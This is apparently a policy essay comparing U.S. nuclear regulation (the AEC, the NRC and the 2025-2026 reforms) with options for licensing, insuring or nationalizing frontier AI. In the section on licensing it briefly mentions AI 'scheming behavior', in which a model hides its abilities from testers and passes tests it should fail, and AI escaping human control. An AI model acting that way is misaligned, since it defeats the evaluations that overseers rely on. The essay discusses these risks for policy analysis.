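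Both historians worked for the NRC, the AEC's successor as regulator. Walker states that the NRC gave him full access to documents and did not interfere with his conclusions, and both historians write critically about the accident study and the cooling tests. They give stronger evidence that promotion affected what the AEC disclosed and which research it funded than that it led the AEC to license a reactor its own staff considered unsafe. But the two problems were connected, because secrecy made safety decisions harder to check.

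### What the 1974 split changed

By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to NRC's *Our History*. Congress also wanted to break up the AEC because the oil embargo had convinced it to put all kinds of energy research in one agency, and the AEC's laboratories could provide much of the staff.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The NRC took over licensing and safety, while the new Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, weapons work and reactor development. Both agencies began work on January 19, 1975. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) adds that the research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and that the NRC and the new department survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. Congress abolished the Joint Committee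 in 1977, so the NRC no longer answered to the committee that had pushed the AEC to license faster.

The NRC had no breeder reactor to pay for and could run its own safety research. But it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and licensed plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. Regulators had also concentrated on large pipe breaks, but at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open instead. The emergency cooling started as designed, but operators misunderstood the problem and reduced the cooling.

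A later case shows that a regulator can go easy on a company without having any duty to promote it. In 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and wanted it to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten away a pineapple-sized area of the reactor vessel's lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to reduce the cost to the owner.

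### The NRC from 2024 to 2026

By the 2020s, the main complaint in Congress was that the NRC was too slow. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the agency to make its reviews more efficient and predictable, and to adopt a new mission statement under which regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The statement the NRC adopted in early 2025 added deployment to its stated mission, which is now to protect the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

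President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300, which he signed on May 23, 2025. The order:

- set a deadline of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor;
- told the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety;
- cut the Safeguards Committee back to the minimum the law required;
- told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that even small radiation doses carry some risk, and the rule that plants keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable."

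The NRC treated this as urgent. During the government shutdown that fall, it suspended normal operations but kept working on the order's tasks and critical safety functions. In July 2026 it proposed replacing the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement with fixed dose thresholds. The proposal would let workers average their doses over several years and let plants sometimes ask for higher dose limits for the public. In September the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor rules, which Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes as a step toward encouraging new nuclear power. In October it finished its first major reactor rule under the order, which lets applicants use test data from Energy Department and military reactor projects.

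GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2026) finds that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, from a workforce of fewer than 3,000. Most of the losses were voluntary retirements. The ADVANCE Act had let the NRC hire faster, pay more and award bonuses, but by July 2026 the agency had given only $335,000 in bonuses, to 18 people. It expected many more applications for new reactor designs.

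The commissioners changed too. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, without giving a cause, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer. Ho Nieh, a former NRC official who had also worked for a nuclear utility, became chairman in early 2026.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president can remove the heads of multimember agencies without cause. The case was about the Federal Trade Commission, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). Ari Peskoe, director of the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, told the reporters that the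 ruling did not explicitly end the job protections at another energy regulator, so further lawsuits are possible.

### Is the NRC promoting nuclear power again?

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that the order makes the NRC less independent and discards established radiation rules without tested replacements. They fear that political pressure will distort the weighing of costs and benefits and force the public to accept more radiation. In June 2026, Nieh defended the NRC's autonomy, saying that "independence does not mean isolation" (the title of Acharya 2026). But he also said that growing demand for electricity required faster licensing.

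Faster licensing does not by itself make the NRC a promoter. A slow review can waste money without making a plant safer, and the ADVANCE Act left the agency's duty to protect the public in place. Unlike the AEC, the NRC does not design or subsidize reactors. The executive order is harder to reconcile with the 1974 split, because it directs a safety regulator to consider the benefits of building more reactors. The president who set that goal can now probably fire commissioners who put it second to safety, so he may control both the NRC and the Energy Department even though they are still separate agencies.

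It is too early to know whether the changes have made plants less safe. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has published a letter to Nieh from two Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray. They support efficient regulation but doubt that the NRC has studied the combined effect of its changes, and they count 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. They asked for any written objections from NRC staff and asked what safety results would make the agency restore a dropped requirement.

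## What licensing or public control of private frontier AI would involve

In 1954 the U.S. government owned the fuel, the laboratories and most of the secrets of atomic energy, and Congress decided how much of this to share with companies. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has been private from the start. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading American models with their own staff and money, so licensing these models would require the government to control technology it has never owned.

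A company makes a model through a training run, a huge calculation on thousands of specialized chips that produces a file of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model responds to requests. The company can keep the model for its own use, sell access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to copy. The same model may write software, answer medical questions, and find security flaws in other people's computers.

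### What the government controlled then and now

| Resource | Nuclear power under the 1954 Act | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Essential input | The AEC owned all enriched uranium and the only plants that made it | Companies own or rent most AI chips, and the government controls exports |
| Knowledge | Reactor data stayed secret until the AEC released it | Companies keep their methods as trade secrets, and the government has classified knowledge of weapons and hacking |
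| Patents | The AEC owned its contractors' inventions and could make other owners share theirs | Companies own their inventions |
| Laboratories and staff | The AEC owned the laboratories, and contractors ran them | Companies own the laboratories and employ the staff |
| Legal title to the product | The government owned every power reactor until the Act allowed private ones | Companies have owned their models from the start |
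| Government purchases | The AEC bought the plutonium that reactors made | Agencies are one group of customers among many |
| Sites and electricity | The AEC approved each reactor site | Data centers need permits, many of them from states and localities |
| Emergencies | The AEC could take back fuel and order plants into operation | The government has general emergency powers over industry |

The AEC could stop a reactor project by refusing fuel, but the government has no equally simple way to stop an AI project. If agencies refuse to buy a company's models, the company loses only their business. Refusing a permit for a data center or power line could delay a training run, but the company might build in another state or abroad. Classified knowledge is useful for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but a company can train and sell a model without that knowledge.

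Emergency powers are broader but are an unreliable basis for routine regulation. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### Why chips are a weaker hold than uranium

Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear fuel. Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects and few companies make them (cited in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

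The argument is strongest for training. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, such as 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Few companies could obtain that many chips unnoticed, so a government that controlled every sale could probably prevent the run.

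Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it with room to spare. A thief who copied the weights could therefore run the model on two ordinary eight-chip AI servers. Sastry and colleagues recognize that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

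A reactor also uses up its fuel, so the AEC could eventually shut one down by refusing to supply more. Chips last for years, and a company cut off from new ones could keep using its old chips and finished models. Counting chips shows how much computing a company could do but not what the computing is for, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. Better training methods also keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed limit on chips becomes less effective over time.

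The U.S. government does not own the chips either. Nvidia and other private companies design them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. American export controls restrict which foreign buyers can get them but do not limit what American buyers train with them.

### The export order of June 2026

As of December 2026, no federal law requires a license to train an AI model or release one to the American public. The main federal policy is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2. It told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. A company could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence,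 would decide which models qualified.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Ten days after the order, the administration required a license under a different law.

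According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed an export license for its Mythos and Fable models. Someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that could let users find and exploit unknown software flaws. The requirement covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off worldwide.

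On June 26, Commerce allowed about 100 companies and agencies to resume using Mythos. OpenAI gave one of its new models a limited release the same day (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

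For those eighteen days, the government had something like the AEC's control over fuel. But it had that power only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. A company that had already checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Commerce also acted through a letter to one company, with no public hearing or published expert review of the kind Congress required for reactors in 1957.

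States have gone further than Congress in writing permanent rules, but their main laws on frontier AI do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Since January 2026, California has required large developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish their plans for managing risk and report safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Illinois passed a law in July that also requires outside audits.

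### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government's power as a customer led to a separate dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricted the military's use of Claude and kept defense contractors from using it for Pentagon work.

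The Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough reason to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a national security risk.

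On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

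The designation is a weaker tool than control of fuel, because Anthropic can still sell to everyone else. It also arose from a dispute over contract terms, so it is not much evidence of how the government would judge whether a model is safe to release.

### Licensing proposals in Congress

The best-known call for licensing came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licenses. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a licensing body that September. By May 2025 Altman had moved away from the idea, telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

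Hawley and Blumenthal's later Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy rather than a licensing system. The program would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

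However, the bill does not require a model to pass the tests. A company could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model was dangerous, and release the model anyway. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements. The program would also develop options, including "potential nationalization," in case AI seemed likely to become able to outperform people at most tasks and escape their control.

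The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later, its sponsors were still asking for a vote and cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. Trump called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a section whose headings match the bill's in a broader draft posted on the U.S. Senate website.

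Other proposals would have the government step in at different times. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill for emergencies, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes one based on audits and reports. Senate negotiators have also discussed letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

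| Proposal | When it would apply | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Test a model if the company agrees |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | From the start of a training run | Require testing, but not block a model because of the results |
| Gottheimer-Lawler bill | Before release | Have the NSA test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
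| Senate draft | Before release | Block an unsafe model |
| Lieu-Moran bill | In certain emergencies | Order a company to shut down a model |
| FRONTIER Act | During development and use, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Require audits, risk assessments and incident reports |

The Senate draft comes closest to the AEC's power to refuse an operating license. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill could repeat one of the AEC's problems, because the NSA would review abilities it may want to use in its own foreign intelligence hacking. In a June 5 memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

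### Equity stakes, nationalization and government laboratories

Instead of licensing the companies, the government could own part or all of them. On June 5 Trump said that it might take shares in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026) notes that Senator Bernie Sanders is also interested in public stakes. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested that the leading companies each give the government a 5 percent stake, according to a Financial Times report (summarized in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

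A stake of that size would give the government a share of the profits but little control. In a company worth $500 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $25 billion, but with ordinary shares the government would have only 5 percent of the votes. The government would also profit when the company released products faster, which could make it a less careful regulator.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer argues against public ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), pointing out that major new technologies regularly bring calls for central management or government ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. That is a reason to be skeptical of such calls, but not proof that they are always wrong.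 In 1946 even conservative members of Congress supported a government monopoly on atomic energy.

Nationalizing frontier AI would be much harder now than nationalizing atomic energy was in 1946, when the government already owned the bomb program. The government would have to pay the owners of companies that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars. The President probably could not act without Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills on his own. Even if the government took over the chips and model weights, it could not make the researchers stay.

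A government laboratory would avoid the seizure. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Hatz also notes proposals for a shared international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics center. Either would need many of the same chips and people as the private companies, so the government might hire those companies to run its laboratory, as the AEC hired General Electric to run Hanford. A public laboratory would only compete with private companies, not replace them, unless Congress also restricted private training.

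### A two-step license for one model

A license could apply to the developer, the training run, the finished model or each use. Licensing only developers would let the government check their security and finances, but a careful company can still produce a dangerous model. Licensing each use makes sense for a medical device with one purpose, but nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. A two-step license would cover the training run and the finished model, much as the 1954 Act covered the construction and operation of a reactor.

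Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100 chips. At the same efficiency as before, this takes about 87 days. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the company spends $4.8 million a day, or about $417 million in total. Its application might go as follows:

1. The company describes the planned run, its security and the dangerous abilities the model might gain, judging from smaller models. This resembles the hazards report for a reactor.
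2. The regulator issues a training permit. The company must guard the weights, limit who can use the unfinished model, and test it after 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations, around days 29 and 58.
3. The second test finds that the model can break into well-defended computers without human help. The permit requires the company to tell the regulator and tighten security before it continues.
4. After training, government experts test the model with classified information about weapons and hacking. An independent panel reviews their work and publishes its opinion, as the Safeguards Committee did for reactors.
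5. The regulator grants a limited deployment license, so that about 100 companies can use the model to fix their own software. The AEC similarly limited the power of some new reactors for up to eighteen months.
6. If nothing serious goes wrong, the company gets a full license. It must ask again before making major changes, such as giving the model new tools.

The division between the two steps suits reactors better than AI. A reactor cannot release radioactive fission products until its owner loads fuel and starts it up, so the AEC could leave some safety questions open during construction. But a model becomes usable during training. Before the company applies for a deployment license, a thief could steal the weights or employees could misuse the model. The company might also let the model write code or run experiments on the company's computers, where a mistake could give the model access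 to outside systems.

A law that controls only deployment would not address these risks. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its deployment ban would not cover a company's own use of a model, however extensive. The training permit would therefore have to include many of the protections that a reactor's operating license provided.

Delay would also cost more relative to the length of the project. By 1970 the AEC took more than eighteen months on average to process a construction permit, about six times as long as this training run. If the chips sat idle during a 30-day review, the company would lose $144 million. It would also have spent most of its money by the time the regulator decided on deployment, which would put pressure on the regulator to approve, as Justice Douglas described in the Fermi case. That pressure might be weaker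 for AI, because a company can retrain a rejected model or use the chips for something else, while a reactor without a license is nearly worthless.

The regulator would also need to decide what counts as safe enough. Hatz cites a proposal by Akash Wasil and colleagues to require developers to show that certain risks are below preset thresholds. According to Ackerman, who objects to the idea, Anthropic has suggested a threshold under which regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Other laws would still apply to smaller harms, but the choice of 50 is as arbitrary as the AEC's radiation limits for reactor sites. Measuring the risk would be even harder than setting a threshold. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists "scheming behavior," in which an AI system hides its true abilities from its operators, and a model that did this could pass a test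 it should have failed.

### How scholars use the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She divides them into work on the early development of the technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The domestic studies, which are fairly new, recommend strong outside regulators, incident reporting, liability rules and oversight from development through deployment. The last recommendation supports requiring a license from the training stage. Hatz reports no lessons from the 1954 change from public to private ownership.

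Her main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This is reasonable, but her choice of studies favors it. She included only studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so scholars who considered the comparison useless were unlikely to be in the sample.

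In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, view the 1954 Act more favorably. They credit it with helping America lead in nuclear technology safely, and want a similarly clear, centralized federal system for AI that encourages commerce. A single regulator did spare reactor builders from conflicting state safety rules. But the AEC also withheld safety information because it wanted to encourage commerce, and utilities ordered few reactors until manufacturers offered them below cost.

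Critics of the comparison often object that AI is general-purpose software, so its regulator would have to consider uses from tutoring to hacking, while a reactor regulator can study one kind of machine at a known site. This objection is stronger against licensing every use than against testing the largest models for a few severe dangers. Other critics in Hatz's review argue that AI changes faster than institutions can respond. The AEC faced a milder version of this problem during the boom in reactor orders in the 1960s.

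Licensing could also lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large developers can afford lawyers and long reviews more easily than new competitors can, which is a reason for caution when an industry leader asks for a license requirement. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this disadvantage by varying developers' duties with their size. But a regulator that dealt mainly with a few of the largest companies would probably depend on them for technical information and hire many of its experts from them.

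## What governments could offer AI developers for accepting a license

In the 1950s the government offered utilities research money, leased fuel and accident indemnity to get them to build licensed reactors. Frontier AI developers already have models, staff and customers, so they need less help. A developer that is free to refuse a license will accept one only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which include delayed releases, the disclosure of secrets and the work of following the rules.

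### A bargain with illustrative numbers

Suppose a license would delay a new model by a month. The delay would cost the developer $100 million in sales lost to rivals that didn't wait, and $50 million in other ways. The developer puts the risk of leaked secrets at $50 million and the cost of audits and extra security at $100 million, which brings the total to $300 million. The government offers legal protection and faster electricity connections that the developer values at $240 million. Accepting would leave the developer $60 million worse off, so it refuses.

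A mandatory license would change the calculation, because rivals would have to wait too. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Millions of dollars | Voluntary license with offers | Mandatory license without offers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost to rivals | 100 | 0 |
| Other costs of delay | 50 | 50 |
| Risk of leaked secrets | 50 | 50 |
| Audits and security | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the offers | −240 | 0 |
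| Net cost to the developer | 60 | 200 |

If the developer thinks Congress might otherwise impose the mandatory license, refusing is no longer free. At a 50 percent chance, refusing has an expected cost of $100 million, so the developer accepts the voluntary license, as it would at any chance above 30 percent. The threat also makes the bargain cheaper for the public. The offers would have to be worth more than $300 million to the developer without the threat, but only more than $200 million at a 50 percent chance.

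The threat has to be believable. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But Stan reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was one of three senators negotiating the bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

### A liability limit and compulsory insurance

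The Price-Anderson Act limited what companies would owe for a reactor accident and required reactor owners to buy insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar arrangement for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Only the developer would be liable, even if it had not been careless. The law would limit its total liability and require it to carry insurance.

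Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so a liability limit set well above a developer's assets, with insurance behind it, would leave victims better off. He doubts that a limit much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful. His argument makes sense for a young company, but Google's parent, Alphabet, is worth trillions of dollars, so a $200 billion limit would protect assets that victims could otherwise claim.

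Trout also wants insurers to act partly as regulators. The most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would replace an uncertain future loss with a definite bill now. He expects insurers to pool their money, as they did for reactors, and then to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. His best evidence is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. Utilities that belong to one of the industry's mutual insurers must also join the institute. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the NRC, and two top executives lost their jobs.

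AI would be harder to insure than reactors. Reddy points out that reactor designs were fairly stable and their failures followed known physics, while AI models change quickly and have no record of catastrophic accidents. However, insurers in 1957 had almost no reactor accidents to study either, and they still sold $60 million of coverage per plant. A lack of data may only limit how much insurance AI companies can buy, but the government would then have to cover more of the risk or leave it with victims.

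Proving what caused the harm could be a bigger problem. If someone used a model for one of many steps in making a biological weapon, victims would struggle to show that the model made the difference. Reddy suggests requiring developers to disclose enough for a court to trace what happened, and having the law presume causation in some cases. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that people may disagree about what counts as an insurable "AI incident." Such definitions mattered to the victims of Three Mile Island, which the NRC did not classify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

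The cost to the public would depend mostly on a probability that nobody knows. A government promise to cover $100 billion of damage above a developer's insurance would cost an average of $100 million a year if the yearly chance of an accident requiring the full payment were one in 1,000, but $1 million a year if it were one in 100,000.

The Trump administration opposes liability exemptions for AI developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to make AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken (2026), *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle (2026)) quoted him as saying, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility."

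Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers for damages (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Increasing developers' liability would give the government more to bargain with, because a developer will give up little for protection from lawsuits it expects to win.

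### Safe harbors for certified developers

A safe harbor protects a company from certain lawsuits or penalties if it meets set conditions. Some appeals courts gave nuclear plants similar protection by treating compliance with federal radiation limits as a plant's entire duty of care.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI developers and given certified developers a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. It would protect the developer from lawsuits over the model's errors if the developer had published details of the model's design and limits and had not been reckless.

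Later proposals kept the private inspectors but did not always offer developers protection from lawsuits. Virginia passed a law on "independent verification organizations" that imposes no requirements, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire one of these organizations, which the Commerce Department would license. The sponsor's outline of the bill, *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), lists no protection from lawsuits in return.

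Safe harbors could fail because developers choose and pay their own inspectors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thinks the auditors that Illinois requires will compete to give developers the least trouble, and that only the risk of a later lawsuit will discourage developers from hiring a lenient one. A safe harbor would remove much of that risk, so people harmed by a badly inspected model might get no compensation. The government could reduce the problem by licensing the inspectors, as the FRONTIER Act would, or by assigning one to each developer. It could also let an inspector's certificate count as evidence of care without blocking a lawsuit.

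### Preemption of state AI laws

Reactor builders dealt with one safety regulator because federal law displaced state radiation rules. Many AI companies want federal law to displace state AI rules too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the order and asked Congress for a permanent national policy, since an executive order cannot override valid state laws by itself (*U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations*, 2025). In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep zoning powers and general laws on fraud and child protection (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

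Later proposals have combined preemption with federal duties:

| Proposal in 2026 | State rules it would displace | What it would require or allow in return |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and outside assessments |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar federal duties, plus emergency orders |
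| Senate draft (September) | State AI laws | A duty to design against catastrophe, and power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's leaked draft (October) | Frontier AI laws, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Outside assessments, and blocking only through a federal court |

Bullock considers preemption a fair concession to developers if a federal rule replaces each kind of state rule it displaces. He opposed the June draft because it also displaced state rules without replacing them. According to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the draft would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated images. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to Bullock's standard. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still calls the bill's preemption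 controversial and objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Preemption would help developers little at the moment, because the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical disclosure rules. It would mainly protect developers from stricter state laws in the future. Federal fines could also be larger than state ones. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day.

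The public would lose states' ability to act when federal rules are too weak. Minnesota's discharge limits may have helped push the AEC to tighten its own, even though the state lost in court. Anthropic's draft bill shows how badly this trade could turn out for the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

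### Protection from sudden federal orders

In June 2026 Anthropic turned off two models because of a Commerce Department export order, without first getting a hearing. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a more predictable procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. The 1954 Act gave reactor owners a milder assurance, that the government would compensate them if it took back their fuel.

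This offer would cost taxpayers almost nothing, and developers may value it highly after the events of 2026. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects the company's experience with a "capricious executive branch." But under the bill, an agency could still give another reason for a restriction, such as export control, so the promise might protect developers less than it seems to. Procedural protection could also go too far. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model. The judge would have to consider the harm from blocking it but, as critics point out, not the harm from leaving it available.

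### Electricity, sites and government contracts

The AEC leased fuel to reactor owners cheaply and promised to buy the plutonium their reactors produced. The closest equivalents for AI are electricity, land for data centers and government purchases.

In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centers to companies that would, among other duties, assess the national security risks of models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July and offered federal sites without that condition. The Energy Department first chose four sites, including Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Paducah, Kentucky, both places where the AEC once enriched uranium.

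Opening a data center sooner is probably worth more to a developer than cheap land. At the chip prices in the earlier training example, opening one with 100,000 chips 60 days early would be worth up to $288 million. The public might pay through higher electricity bills if other customers shared the cost of new power lines. The government would also lose most of its leverage once the data center was running. It could keep some by writing the license requirement into the lease and making renewal depend on meeting it.

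Contracts are a weaker incentive. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth less than half the cost of the training run in that example, and the company risked losing the Pentagon's business rather than drop its limits on military use. Agencies could still agree to buy only licensed models. This would cost taxpayers little where several developers had licenses, but it could fail if an agency badly wanted an unlicensed model, because the agency would then have a reason to press for quick approval.

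### Threat information and help with security

In the 1950s, the AEC gave company engineers and insurance executives security clearances so that they could study secret reactor data. Today, the government could give licensed developers classified warnings about foreign hackers and help them protect their model weights. This offer would require the government to give up less than most incentives would, because the public also benefits when nobody steals a dangerous model.

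A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, including from antitrust claims. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have renewed it. Reserving urgent warnings for licensed developers would be a mistake, because a thief could steal the weights from an unlicensed one. More expensive help, such as testing a developer's defenses, would be a better reward for accepting a license.

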